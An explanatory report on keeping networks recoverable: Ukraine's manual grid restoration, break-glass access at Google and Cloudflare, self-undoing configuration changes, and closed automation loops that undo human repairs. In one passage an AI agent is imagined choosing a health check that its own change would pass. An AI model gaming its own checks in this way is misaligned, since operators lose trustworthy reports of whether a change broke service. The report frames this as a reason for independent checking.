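An attack on Ukraine's electricity grid shows what people can do when they still have a manual method. On 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the computers at three regional power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reports that the attack on one company began at about 3:35 p.m. and disconnected 30 substations for three hours.

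The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that passed remote commands to the substations, so operators could not log back in and reverse what had happened. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. Zetter (2016) reports in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* that power was back everywhere within one to six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. Zetter adds that many control systems on the US grid have no manual backup.

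The Ukrainian crews had lost remote access, but they could still reach the equipment on foot, knew how to operate it and knew which state to restore. The task also suited manual work, because a trained person standing next to a breaker can tell whether it is open or closed. A faulty router, by contrast, may look the same as a healthy one until somebody who knows what to check logs in. Restarting the Optus routers in 2023 was about as simple as the crews' task, but at Rogers a restart alone would probably not have been enough. The Ukrainian case is therefore strong evidence for keeping manual controls, but weaker evidence that engineers could rebuild a complicated network configuration by hand. It also does not test Bainbridge's argument, because nobody measured how much the crews had practised.

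### Practice, and what it costs

Bainbridge's most direct remedy is to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. A network team could similarly give some routine faults back to people, but it would lose much of the benefit of automation. For each of the ten engineers in the earlier example to handle one fault a month, the team needs 120 faults a year. Automation leaves ten, so people would have to take back 110 of the 190 that software could repair, or 58%. Customers would wait longer for those repairs unless the team chose faults where a spare link was already carrying the traffic.

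Engineers can also practise on faults that software has already repaired. A colleague replays the alarms and measurements, hides the answer and asks for a diagnosis. If an AI agent advises the team, engineers can write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's. Both exercises need few resources and can't break the network. Singh and colleagues mention the second among the ways institutions keep people involved, along with requiring staff to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI.

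Simulators let operators practise on faults that have never happened. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only training fast physical reactions required a realistic one. That suits networks, where engineers can learn a lot from a few spare or virtual routers. But they also have to see faults develop, such as routes flooding a core over several minutes, so screenshots aren't enough.

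Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because no simulator can include a fault its designers have not imagined. The pilots' results support this. Those who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better in the simulator than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. A network team that rehearses the same router failure every year could have the same problem. Optus practised for smaller failures but had no plan for losing 90 routers at once.

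Live drills, in which staff switch off part of the real network or its automation, can reveal problems that a simulator leaves out, such as an emergency login that no longer works. Google's handbook recommends regular drills to preserve skill, and Facebook's storm drills helped it restart its services in 2021. Staff should know that drills take place, even if they don't know when. Bainbridge warns against keeping operators alert by making the automation fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

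Practice takes a modest amount of working time. If each of the ten engineers practices one day a month, the team spends 120 working days a year on it, which is about half of one person's job and roughly 5% of the team's time. Malik reports that automation freed 40% of on-call engineering time at Microsoft. An operator with a similar saving could use a small part of it for practice.

Managers may still prefer to spend the saving elsewhere. Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how much work to leave with people when AI does it better. Keeping people involved lowers output today but preserves skill for when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has less reason to preserve that skill. The firm also loses some of its investment when engineers change jobs, although offering work that builds skill may attract good staff. The model is theoretical and treats a failure as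 lost output on a task. On a national network, a failure can also cut off emergency calls, so practice may be worth funding even when failures are very rare.

The risk that live drills will cause outages is a more serious objection than the staff time they take. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator holds 12 live drills a year and each has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a one-hour outage. The drills then cause an average of 0.024 hours of outage a year. If the operator also has a major outage once every ten years and the drills shorten it by three hours, they prevent an average of 0.3 hours a year, more than 12 times as much. The drills would cause as much outage time as they prevent if one in 40 caused an outage.

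The three hours saved are the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has measured how much faster engineers restore a network when they have practised in drills. An operator that has never held a live drill also has no reason to assume that only one drill in 500 will go wrong. It can rehearse in a laboratory first, then at a single site with spare capacity, with someone beside the equipment to reverse the test by hand.

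## Emergency access at Google and Cloudflare

Engineers who have practised a repair still need permission to carry it out. Large operators have spent years removing their staff's standing access, because people with unrestricted access cause outages too. In an emergency, an engineer must regain that access, even though the systems that grant it may be down. Google and Cloudflare have both described how they handle this, and both have had outages that tested their procedures.

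### Google's case for keeping people out

Google's Zero Touch Production rule allows three ways to change a live system: automation makes the change, software checks it in advance, or an engineer uses break-glass access that leaves an audit record. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) justifies the rule with three outage scenarios but doesn't link them to particular incidents.

In the first, an engineer wants to shut down a service in a cluster with no users (a cluster is a group of servers that software manages together). She mistypes the name or pastes the command into the wrong window, and shuts down a busy cluster instead. Another involves a malicious employee, or an attacker who has stolen an engineer's credentials. In the last, an engineer writes a quick script to restart some servers and delete old data. A mistake with a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any name, makes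 the script apply to every machine. No colleague has reviewed the script and nothing limits its speed, so it takes effect everywhere at once.

*Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar mistake at Google, in which a misconfigured wildcard drained hundreds of network devices instead of the intended two. For changes that could affect many devices, Google now requires a list of devices to drain and a second list, from a separate source, of devices to leave alone. The software rejects the change if the lists conflict.

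The danger grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that each service needs 14 engineers to share on-call duty, and that each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage. For one service, the chance of at least one such outage is

1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4%

For 100 services with 1,400 engineers, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 75%

A careful engineer may feel that she doesn't need supervision, and she may be right, but the company has to plan for all 1,400.

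Czapiński and Wolafka classified a sample of Google's postmortems and estimated that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they counted as in scope. They say this would have saved much more than the rule cost to introduce. Both engineers were promoting the rule, and even if their estimate is accurate, the rule would not have affected most of those outages.

They also admit that automation makes mistakes, but argue that a company has to fix a program only once, while people keep joining and leaving. That is true of a particular bug, but the bug can do serious damage the first time it occurs. Google's *Emergency Response*, a chapter of its site reliability engineering handbook, describes a program for closing down small server sites. During a routine test, the program requested a list of machines at one site and received an empty reply. It passed the empty list to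 a database that treated it as every machine, and began wiping disks at all the small sites worldwide. Engineers disabled the automation and moved users to larger sites within an hour. They then reinstalled the machines by a simplified manual process, which took three days to restore most of the capacity.

Zero Touch Production therefore restricts programs as well as people. Each program gets only the permissions it needs, rate limits keep it from changing everything at once, and a central safety check can freeze all changes during an outage.

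The rule is harder to apply to AI agents. The argument for trusting automation is that a repaired program stays repaired, which is less certain for an agent that may choose differently next time. An operator would be safer sending an agent's changes through the same checks as an engineer's.

### How an engineer gets emergency access

In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022) describe how their team, which runs security services, applies the rule. Automation makes most changes. Where it can't, an engineer works through a tool that limits what she can do. If no tool fits, she sends a colleague the exact command and her reason for running it, and the colleague's approval lets her run that command once. This takes about a minute.

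She may use break-glass access only if all of the following are true:

- an incident needs an immediate change;
- the tools are down or can't make that change;
- the approval system is down too;
- she is someone who should have access to the affected system.

The last condition means that an emergency removes steps from the process but does not let more people into the system.

What she can do next depends on what has failed. Google's engineers normally work through a proxy, a program that receives a request, checks and records it, and then carries it out. Czapiński and Wolafka give a fallback for each part:

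| What has failed | Emergency fallback |
|---|---|
| The approval service | The engineer makes the change alone and gives a reason, which should alert security staff |
| A service the proxy needs | The proxy's own team switches it to an emergency mode, for example storing audit records locally |
| The proxy | The engineer asks for temporary membership of a group with direct access |

Neither talk explains how she proves her identity when the login system is down, which can happen even at Google. In February 2017 a fault in Google's login tokens signed millions of users out of their accounts. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) says Google's staff had expected to manage such incidents over Hangouts and Meet, which relied on the same logins.

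One common solution is to let routers check an engineer's identity without contacting a central server. The company gives her a hardware key and a signed certificate in advance, and stores its public key on every router. When she connects, the router sends her a random number. Her hardware key signs the number, and the router checks both that signature and the company's signature on the certificate. The certificate contains an expiry time, which the router can enforce with its own clock.

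With this method, a router that is cut off can't learn that the company has cancelled a certificate. A certificate that lasts a year will keep working through a long outage, even if someone has stolen it. One that lasts a day is much safer, but the engineer needs a new one every day, and the service that issues it may be down. An operator can reduce both risks by issuing certificates that last about as long as its worst plausible outage and renewing them well before they expire.

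Guards or locks can also help identify people seeking emergency access. Google, for example, keeps secure rooms with backup access to its live systems. The doors to such rooms must work when the network is down, and Facebook's doors reportedly did not in 2021.

After each emergency use, a separate Google team asks the engineer to justify it. Beekley and Bird say nobody on their team has standing access they can use alone. In the year the team began enforcing the policy, the team's use of manual commands approved by colleagues fell by half.

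### A five-minute rollback and a four-hour outage

The handbook describes an undated incident in which Google used its secure rooms. On a Friday, an engineer sent a configuration change worldwide to the systems that protect Google's services from abuse. The change triggered a bug that made nearly all of Google's public services crash and restart repeatedly. Many internal applications also failed. Some on-call engineers thought the office network was down and went to the secure rooms.

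The engineer who had made the change reversed it within five minutes, without knowing that the public services had failed. Most services then began to recover, although some took up to an hour. Google attributes the quick response partly to luck. The engineer happened to be following staff chat channels, which was not a normal part of a release, and noticed complaints about office access right after the change.

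The handbook doesn't say that the engineer was in a secure room, so the incident is weak evidence that the rooms shorten outages. It is better evidence for keeping backup command-line tools and access methods, which worked, and for having the engineer who makes a change watch its effects. Google also found that its engineers needed to know the backup tools better and test them more often. If the outage had lasted longer, they would have struggled to investigate it because many of their usual tools were also crashing.

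Recovery was much slower on 2 June 2019. According to Google Cloud (2019), maintenance automation at one location made a list of programs to stop. Because of a bug and two configuration errors, the list included programs that ran the network's control plane in several other locations. The automation stopped them all at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time.

The network was designed to keep forwarding traffic for a while without its control plane, and it did so for several minutes. The affected locations then withdrew BGP routes between them, and the remaining links became congested. Alerts reached engineers within two minutes of the start of the incident, but their diagnostic tools shared the congested links with other traffic. Some engineers travelled to secure facilities, and the team reduced less important traffic to free capacity. Both measures were planned backups, but using them made diagnosis take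 longer.

The engineers found the cause after 76 minutes and stopped the maintenance automation. That did not restore the network, because the stopped control programs had lost their configuration data. Engineers needed another 62 minutes to start distributing a rebuilt configuration, and network capacity began to return 76 minutes after that. Full service resumed at 4:10 p.m., 4 hours and 25 minutes after the incident began.

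About 70% of the outage therefore came after the diagnosis. Better emergency access might have shortened the first 76 minutes, but a saved configuration would have helped more. Google said it would store the configuration at each location and expected this to cut recovery time by a factor of ten. It also planned to let the network run longer without its control plane and to test its emergency tools against similar failures.

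### What Google found in its postmortems

Both outages began while people or software were changing something, as network failures at Google often do. Govindan and colleagues studied 103 postmortems of network failures over two years. In nearly 70 of them, a management operation such as an upgrade was in progress on the part of the network that failed.

The operation did not always cause the failure, since on a network under constant maintenance some failures will coincide with maintenance by chance. The study also counted each kind of failure once, however often it recurred. Liu, Scott and colleagues (2024) claim more directly in *CAPA* that management operations had caused at least 58% of outages in Google's data centre networks since 2018.

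Govindan and colleagues also found failures that made the network harder to inspect or control. In one, both sets of monitoring collectors were inside the cluster that failed, so engineers took a long time to find the cause. Google connects its control software to its switches through separate, out-of-band networks, and complete failures of such a network caused three of the incidents.

Govindan and colleagues recommend that operators change their networks often, because engineers and software handle rare changes badly. Google tries to introduce new features and configurations every week, in small steps. Each new technology also has a "big red button", a control that lets an operator immediately return to the older method. The button makes rollback simpler, as long as the older method still works.

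The later system that Liu and colleagues describe separates the software that plans changes from the software that keeps traffic moving. The planning software may use any of Google's services. The software that keeps traffic moving may not depend on services outside its own cluster's network, with a few exceptions that have tested fallbacks. Engineers can therefore restart a cluster's network even if Google's shared storage and login systems are down. Every planned change must pass through a small set of programs between the planning software and the traffic software. These programs limit the speed of the change, check that enough capacity remains, and stop the change if the network's health declines.

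These limits have reduced the damage from at least one mistake by automation. A bug changed the intended design of every cluster network in the world, and other software began a huge number of operations to make the real networks match. The intermediate programs let only a few of these operations through and raised an alarm about the backlog. The same limits would apply to an AI agent with a mistaken plan if it had no other way to reach the switches.

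Google removed circular dependencies from the software that carries traffic but accepted them elsewhere. Engineers who work on that software have to do without convenient shared services, and requiring this of every team would take a lot of extra work. The planning software and the intermediate programs can therefore still fail in a very large outage. For such an outage, Google gives engineers separate break-glass tools that don't rely on the shared services.

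Between 2018 and 2022, incidents caused by management operations fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%, after adjusting for the network's growth. Liu and colleagues couldn't run a controlled trial, but they say this system was Google's main investment in reliability over the period. The trend is also sensitive to single events, since the June 2019 outage alone accounted for 73% of the outage time in their five years of data.

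### How Cloudflare's own products locked people out

Cloudflare sells security and delivery services to websites, and uses the same products to protect its internal tools. This creates a circular dependency.

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare's network had serious failures for about 2 hours and 10 minutes. An automatic update to its bot-detection software reached data centres in hundreds of cities almost at once. The update file was faulty, and the software that read it crashed instead of using a safe default.

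Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published a month later, says that the company's security systems kept staff from tools they needed and that some internal systems had also failed. Cloudflare's customer login page used Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, which was down. As a result, customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token for Cloudflare's programming interface could not change their settings when many urgently wanted to.

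One of Cloudflare's emergency controls had already failed this way during an outage in June. The control, an override for disconnecting devices from the company's WARP service, was unavailable because it relied on the data store that had failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

A second outage, on 5 December, began when Cloudflare engineers used a killswitch, a control meant for emergencies. To protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, they had begun gradually giving Cloudflare's servers more memory for inspecting web requests. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new setting, so they turned it off with the killswitch, which sent that change to every server within seconds.

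In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) says that the engineers followed a standard procedure and that the killswitch had worked in past incidents. But nobody had used it on this type of rule before, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Requests making up about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed. Engineers declared an incident three minutes after the change and reversed the change 21 minutes after that. Cloudflare says that access restrictions slowed the repair in both outages, but does not say by how much.

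### What Cloudflare had repaired by late 2026

Cloudflare gave the repair programme priority over all other work. It promised to introduce configuration changes gradually, make its software fail more safely, and improve break-glass access. It also planned to remove circular dependencies or give staff a quick way around them. On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the programme was complete.

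Before the programme, only a handful of people at Cloudflare could use the emergency paths, and those paths reached few tools. Cloudflare reviewed the tools that staff need to see, diagnose and change its systems, and built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. After exercises with small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare does not report how quickly they gained access or which paths failed, so it is unclear how well the paths worked.

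Cloudflare has mostly worked around the circular dependencies in its internal tools. It still protects those tools with its own products, and has backup paths for use when the products fail. This is reasonable for a security company, since replacing the products would cost a lot and might weaken everyday protection. But staff will have to keep testing the 18 backup paths as long as the dependencies remain. Cloudflare did not say in its completion announcement whether the customer login page can now work without Turnstile.

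Cloudflare has also reduced the need for its emergency paths. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages and automatically reverses them if it detects a problem. If a server receives a file it can't read, it should keep using the previous one. AI tools check new code against the company's engineering rules, and people must review anything the tools flag. Cloudflare says most configuration changes now go out gradually, so some can still reach the whole network at once.

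In the latest incident, on 26 November 2026, customers had trouble with Cloudflare's dashboard and programming interface for 2 hours and 13 minutes. According to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Nov 26, 2026* (2026), which reproduces the company's status updates, engineers put a fix in place after 36 minutes. Cached files and security features kept working, so the failure was much smaller than the one a year earlier. Customers again had trouble changing their settings, but Cloudflare didn't mention Turnstile or logins in its updates. It also didn't give a cause or say whether staff needed their emergency access.

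### Keeping emergency access working, rare and secure

An emergency path that engineers seldom use can stop working without anyone noticing. A team renames a server, replaces a login service or changes a firewall, and the path fails months later. Suppose such changes break a path about once a year on average, and that each test finds the fault and engineers fix it at once. With T years between tests, the share of time the path is broken is

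1 − (1 − e⁻ᵀ) / T

With yearly tests, the path is broken about 37% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 4% and weekly tests to 1%.

The recovery steps can be faulty too. In one exercise, Google blocked access to one test database out of a hundred, and staff and customers unexpectedly lost access to important systems. Engineers tried to reverse the change, but the rollback failed because nobody had tested it. They restored access within an hour using a different method they had already tested. Walcer and colleagues report that during a YouTube outage in 2016, an untried way of shedding load made the failure spread.

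To prevent this, Liu and colleagues regularly test break-glass tools on a small scale and build them from much of the same code as the everyday tools. Engineers find bugs in shared code sooner because it is in constant use, but a serious bug could disable both sets of tools. A sensible compromise is to share the code that sends commands to equipment while keeping login, storage and network connections separate. Drills also keep engineers in practice.

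If the emergency path is quicker than the approved one, engineers under pressure may start using it for ordinary work, bypassing the company's checks. Google's best defence is probably the one-minute approval, which leaves engineers little reason to avoid the normal route. They also treat missing or broken tools as problems to fix, so that the next person won't need to work around them. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. Drills need to be counted separately, or they could hide misuse.

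Close scrutiny could also discourage an engineer from using emergency access when she should. Google writes its postmortems without assigning blame, and reviews of emergency access should work the same way. If an engineer reasonably believed that customers were losing service, the reviewer should ask why the normal tools weren't enough rather than why she bypassed them.

The most difficult objection to emergency access is that attackers will look for it. It lets someone run a command without a colleague's approval, so one stolen identity may be enough for an attacker to do the same. An attacker might even disable the approval service to make emergency access available. Operators can limit the damage by making access temporary, restricting it to systems the person normally works on, and alerting security staff at once. If the outage blocks the alert, the equipment should keep a local record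 that the person using the access can't erase.

Wider access also gives attackers more people to target. If each person with emergency credentials has a 0.1% chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.5% for five people and 18% for 200. But all five people may be asleep, travelling or cut off when a national network fails. An operator can train 200 people but give emergency credentials only to those on duty. It can also require two of them to act together for the most dangerous commands. AI agents should not hold these credentials, because break-glass access bypasses the checks that would limit an agent's mistakes.

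## Internet standards for management channels and automatic undo

Google and Cloudflare built their own emergency access, which few operators can afford to do. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most internet standards, has published two mechanisms that any router maker can adopt: a management channel that keeps working when the ordinary configuration is wrong, and timed rollback. Both could protect networks run by AI agents as well as those run by people, but a closed loop can defeat them by repeating the change that caused the trouble.

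### A management channel that routers build themselves

A management network that relies on the operator's ordinary routes creates a circular dependency. *An Autonomic Control Plane (ACP)*, by Eckert, Behringer and Bjarnason, illustrates this with a US regulator's report on an outage in which engineers misdiagnosed a fault and disabled a link. They realised their mistake almost at once but could not restore the link, because their remote tools relied on the same paths.

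The Autonomic Control Plane is a separate encrypted network that runs over the same cables and routers. The routers set it up in five steps:

1. The operator gives each router a certificate that contains its identity and its address on the management channel.
2. The router creates a second, virtual router inside itself, with its own routing table.
3. It looks for neighbours on every physical port. For this it uses link-local addresses, which a router generates for itself and which work only across a single link.
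4. When it finds a neighbour, the two check each other's certificates and set up an encrypted tunnel.
5. The routers exchange routes through these tunnels, using a separate routing protocol, until each can reach all the others.

Almost none of this appears in the router's normal configuration, so an engineer or an AI agent editing that configuration has little opportunity to break it. If a controller installs a bad route that sends all management traffic to a router that discards it, ordinary logins fail, but a login over the Autonomic Control Plane still works because it uses the other routing table and crosses each cable with addresses that the controller never set. The channel survives a wrong filter or address for the same reason.

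On most routers, the common command that sets a port to "down" can still cut the management channel, because it switches off the physical connection as well as customers' traffic. Eckert and colleagues recommend splitting the command in two. Setting a port to "admin down" would block everything except the management channel, and a separate command would switch the port off completely. The router could refuse the second command if it arrived through the port being disabled. Facebook has not published the command that caused its 2021 outage, so it is unclear whether this kind of management channel would have survived it.

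### Crashed routers and cut cables

Telecom operators have built physically separate management networks since the late 1990s. *Using an Autonomic Control Plane for Stable Connectivity of Network Operations* (Eckert and Behringer, 2018) notes that many smaller operators can't afford one. It presents the Autonomic Control Plane as a cheaper substitute but acknowledges that it can never be as separate as a physical network.

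The difference matters most when a router crashes. The Autonomic Control Plane runs on the router's own processor and memory, so if the whole router freezes, the channel to it is lost. Engineers also lose access to any router they could reach only through the frozen one. At Rogers, where the core routers crashed, the channel would probably have failed too. A modem connected to a maintenance port is more likely to work, because it has its own path to the site and the port may respond when the rest of the router doesn't. If the port doesn't respond either, a remotely controlled power switch can restart the router.

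A cut cable is less serious as long as another path exists, because the channel runs over every suitable physical link and finds a new route by itself. If the cut divides the network in two, Eckert and colleagues expect each half to keep a working channel. But engineers in the operations centre can reach only their own half, so a large operator needs an entry point in each region. A site that loses its last cable needs a satellite connection, or a mobile connection that doesn't depend on the same cable.

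The channel may also be slow, because many routers would encrypt and forward its traffic in software rather than specialised hardware. It would be fast enough for typing commands, but at an assumed 2 megabits per second, a 1-gigabyte copy of a router's operating system would take more than an hour to arrive and would compete with the engineers' logins. Eckert and Behringer therefore want bulk transfers to use the ordinary network and wait if that network is down. An AI agent that collected detailed logs from hundreds of routers during an outage could overload the channel in the same way, so an operator should limit how much of the channel's capacity software can use.

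The design can also create new circular dependencies. The channel's addresses don't show where a router is, so Eckert and Behringer suggest giving the routers descriptive names in DNS. An operator that did this would need a copy of the names that it could reach without its own network, or it would risk the kind of lockout that Facebook reportedly had. The channel's tunnels also close when a certificate expires, and a router whose clock has reset after a battery failure may reject valid certificates.

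There is little public evidence that operators use the Autonomic Control Plane. Eckert and colleagues base their operating advice on experience with a commercial version that predates the standard, but they don't say how many networks ran it. Gradual adoption is awkward because automatic discovery stops at any router that doesn't support the channel. The operator can bridge the gap with a tunnel, but the tunnel depends on ordinary routing, and the channel was supposed to work without it.

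It probably makes sense for most operators to run a physically separate path to core sites and, where the routers support it, to use an Autonomic Control Plane for the many smaller sites that would otherwise have no second path.

### A change that undoes itself

Timed rollback undoes a change unless it is confirmed in time, which restores access without a second path. The standard version is the confirmed commit in NETCONF, a protocol that lets software configure routers. Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, quotes the rule requiring the undo. Juniper's router guide, *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, gives a default timeout of 600 seconds.

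Suppose an engineer installs a new filter at 02:00 and has accidentally blocked her own management traffic:

| Time | What the router does | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | Applies the filter and starts a 10-minute timer | Watches for problems before confirming |
| 02:00:05 | Begins discarding management traffic | Loses contact and can't confirm |
| 02:00:05 to 02:10:00 | Keeps the faulty filter in force | Waits, or sends someone to the site |
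| 02:10:00 | Reloads the previous configuration | Logs in again and looks for the mistake |

The router may recover sooner if the confirmed commit is not "persistent". A message on the IETF's NETCONF mailing list explains that a persistent confirmed commit continues when the engineer's session ends. Without that option, the router undoes the change as soon as it detects that the session has ended, although a router that has stopped receiving packets may take a while to detect this.

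A short timer limits the length of a lockout, but a long one gives damage more time to appear. Suppose the damage from bad changes takes five minutes to appear on average, and that the delay follows an exponential distribution. If the engineer confirms just before the deadline, the share of bad changes that reveal themselves in time is

1 − e^(−T/5)

where T is the length of the timer in minutes. Five minutes catches 63% of them, ten minutes 86% and thirty minutes 99.8%. But if the change locks her out at once, the thirty-minute timer also leaves the network broken for half an hour.

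She can avoid most of this tradeoff by using two timers in a row. The first lasts two minutes, long enough to find out whether she can still log in. Before it runs out, she issues a second confirmed commit with a one-hour timer and watches for slower damage. If she never gives the final confirmation, the router returns to the configuration it had before the first commit.

### When timed rollback fails

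If a router crashes and restarts before the timer's deadline, the text in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* requires it to restore the earlier configuration. But a router that freezes without restarting may never act on the timer. The crash may also happen on a different machine from the one that was changed. At Rogers, for example, undoing the change might still have left the core down.

Timed rollback also does not protect against damage that appears after the final confirmation. A change that slowly uses up a router's memory may cause no problems for a day, and Microsoft's faulty Windows fix caused no problems for months.

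Automation adds a problem because the software that makes a change often confirms it too. Suppose a controller installs the filter, checks 20 seconds later that the router responds and its ports are up, and confirms the change. With this check, the timer protects only the controller's access to the router. If the filter blocks customers' traffic but not management traffic, the check passes and the router keeps the faulty filter.

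A separate management channel makes this mistake easier to make. On an ordinary network, a bad route often cuts off the controller along with the customers, so the confirmation never arrives and the router undoes the change. With an Autonomic Control Plane, the controller stays connected and can confirm a change that has disconnected everyone else. Eckert and Behringer also note that management computers connected only to the channel can't directly test whether the ordinary network works.

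The health check therefore has to follow the path that customers use. A telecom operator could place test devices at customers' locations, have them load a web page and make a test emergency call, and compare total traffic with its level before the change. A program separate from the one that made the change should judge the results. This separation matters even more when an AI agent makes the change, because the agent might otherwise choose a test that its change was likely to pass.

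When a change covers many routers, the controller should confirm it only after every router has passed its checks, and otherwise let every timer run out. Suppose a controller updates 40 routers and loses contact with 15. If it confirms the change on the other 25, the 15 return to their old settings and the network is left in a mixed state that nobody has tested.

Timed rollback is much easier to obtain than an Autonomic Control Plane. Juniper and Nokia support it, and IP Infusion's *NetConf User Guide* describes it for the company's OcNOS software. Nokia excludes some changes, including those to settings for lawful interception of calls and data. No survey appears to show how often operators use timed rollback. Rogers had not configured it in 2022, so a router's support for the feature is little evidence that a network is protected. Researchers are building undo systems specifically for AI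 agents, but an operator can already require an agent to use a timer for any change to a router that supports one.

### Intent-based networking and the place of people

Under timed rollback an engineer still chooses the settings, but intent-based networking leaves that choice to software. *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as a set of goals and outcomes for a network, stated without specifying how to achieve them. The paper comes from a research group and is not a standard, but it gives an unusually clear account of what the software does and what it leaves to people.

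One example of intent is an instruction to make sure certain private networks always have a backup path. Telling a router to use a particular address is configuration, because it specifies a setting rather than an outcome. Telling software to send an alert when a link passes a certain load is only a rule, because a person has already decided what should trigger the alert.

The software first helps the operator turn a loosely worded request into a precise one, asking for clarification if necessary. It translates that request into settings and installs them on the routers. It then keeps measuring the network and comparing its behaviour with the operator's intent. Clemm and colleagues call it "intent drift" when a network meets its intent at first but gradually stops doing so.

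They describe a closed inner loop that corrects drift without human involvement, and an outer loop that includes the operator, who reads the software's reports and may change the intent. People therefore state goals, settle conflicts between those goals and supervise the results. They are not expected to adjust individual routers, although they may have to in an outage.

Clemm and colleagues consider what happens when a stated intent is wrong or an attacker has altered it. They suggest that the software should be able to detect harmful behaviour, return to an earlier "safe" state, keep errors from spreading and let people supervise it more closely when necessary. They don't describe a control that stops the inner loop while somebody works on the network by hand.

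### How a closed loop undoes a human repair

Suppose two links connect a pair of cities, and the stated intent is to keep both in service so that each can back up the other. One link develops a fault that corrupts 2% of its packets. It still counts as "up", and the software doesn't measure corruption.

At 03:04:00 an engineer disables the faulty link by hand. Its traffic moves to the other link and customers' connections improve. At 03:04:40 the closed loop checks the network, finds one link in service instead of two, and treats the difference as drift. By 03:04:50 it has switched the faulty link back on, and the corruption returns.

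The software has done what its designers intended. Clemm and colleagues list "lower-level management operations" that inadvertently conflict with the intent as a cause of drift, and the engineer's command fits that description. The software has no information that would distinguish her repair from a mistake.

Worse, if she doesn't know that the loop has reversed her change, she sees the errors stop and then come back, and may conclude that she disabled the wrong link. She could then spend an hour investigating healthy equipment.

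A loop can defeat timed rollback in the same way. In the earlier example, the router removes the faulty filter at 02:10. If the loop's target still includes the filter, the loop reinstalls it by 02:11 with a new ten-minute timer, so the network works for only one minute in every eleven. To prevent this, the software has to treat an automatic rollback as a failed change, remove the change from its target and alert somebody.

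The proper way to make the repair last is to use the outer loop and amend the intent to leave out the faulty link. This works if the intent system is running and the engineer can reach it. In an outage, she may have only a cable to the router's maintenance port, and the intent system may have failed.

### What a pause control has to do

Operators therefore need a way to pause the loop. The pause should stop software from changing the network but let it keep measuring and reporting, because engineers need the measurements for the repair. It should also cover every program that can change the affected routers. If the engineer pauses only the main controller, a second one that manages traffic on the same links may still reverse her work.

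The pause must also stop changes already in progress. A controller that stops making new plans but still applies the changes in its queue could overwrite a repair, much as a delayed program at AWS overwrote a newer plan in October 2025.

The pause is safest when the routers themselves enforce it, refusing changes from the automation's accounts until a person allows them again. The engineer can then set it from a maintenance port even if she can't reach the controller. The pause also holds if the controller crashes and restarts, or if a standby copy with no record of the pause takes over. NETCONF already lets one session lock a router's configuration against others, but the lock ends with the session, so it stops protecting the router if the engineer's connection drops. An Autonomic Control Plane makes enforcement on the router more important, because it could let a faulty controller keep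 changing routers when the ordinary network is down.

Pausing everything may interrupt repairs to other faults, a risk that AWS's engineers took when they turned off automatic failover. For a single faulty link, the engineer should be able to pause changes to only that link and its two routers. She also needs a wider control for when she doesn't know which software is causing the trouble.

Somebody also has to end the pause. If it ends automatically after an hour, the loop may undo the repair while the engineer is asleep. If it has no time limit, the operator may forget it and leave part of the network without automatic repairs for months. A reasonable compromise is an alarm that repeats until a named person extends or ends the pause.

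Pausing the software doesn't change the stated intent. Clemm and colleagues expect intent to stay in force unless somebody says otherwise, so when the loop resumes, its target still includes both links. Before ending the pause, the engineer has to repair the link or amend the intent to exclude it. Before resuming, the software should list every change it would make. If the list includes "enable the link", she has not finished. She should also give the exception a review date, or the two cities could remain without a backup link long after a technician has repaired the cable.

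A permanent order of priority would also help. Clemm and colleagues suggest that security goals could sit at a deeper level, where they override other intent and ordinary operations can't modify them. An operator could do the same with emergency instructions from people, so that "keep this link off" outranks "keep both links in service".

It is hard to tell how many networks have closed loops that could reverse a repair. Clemm and colleagues report a significant number of commercial products, but they also complain of "intent-washing", in which sellers apply the word "intent" to older technology. They count 411 research papers on intent in networking over about a decade, which measures academic interest rather than use. NGMN's estimate that most operators are at Level 2 or 3 suggests that people still make or share many of the decisions.

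### Checking a change before it reaches the network

An operator can avoid some repairs by testing changes before making them. A verification program reads the proposed configuration of every router, works out where each would send its traffic, and checks that the network would still meet stated requirements, such as a hospital being able to reach an emergency call centre. The best-known free tool, Batfish, does this using a hand-written model of router behaviour.

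*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba uses its own verifier every day on its worldwide network. The tool handles on the order of 100 requests a week and prevents roughly ten incidents a year. It has helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. If the number of other incidents stayed the same, misconfiguration incidents fell by about 96%, from 56 to about two for every 44 other incidents. The verifier was only one contributor to this drop, and the underlying figures are Alibaba's own.

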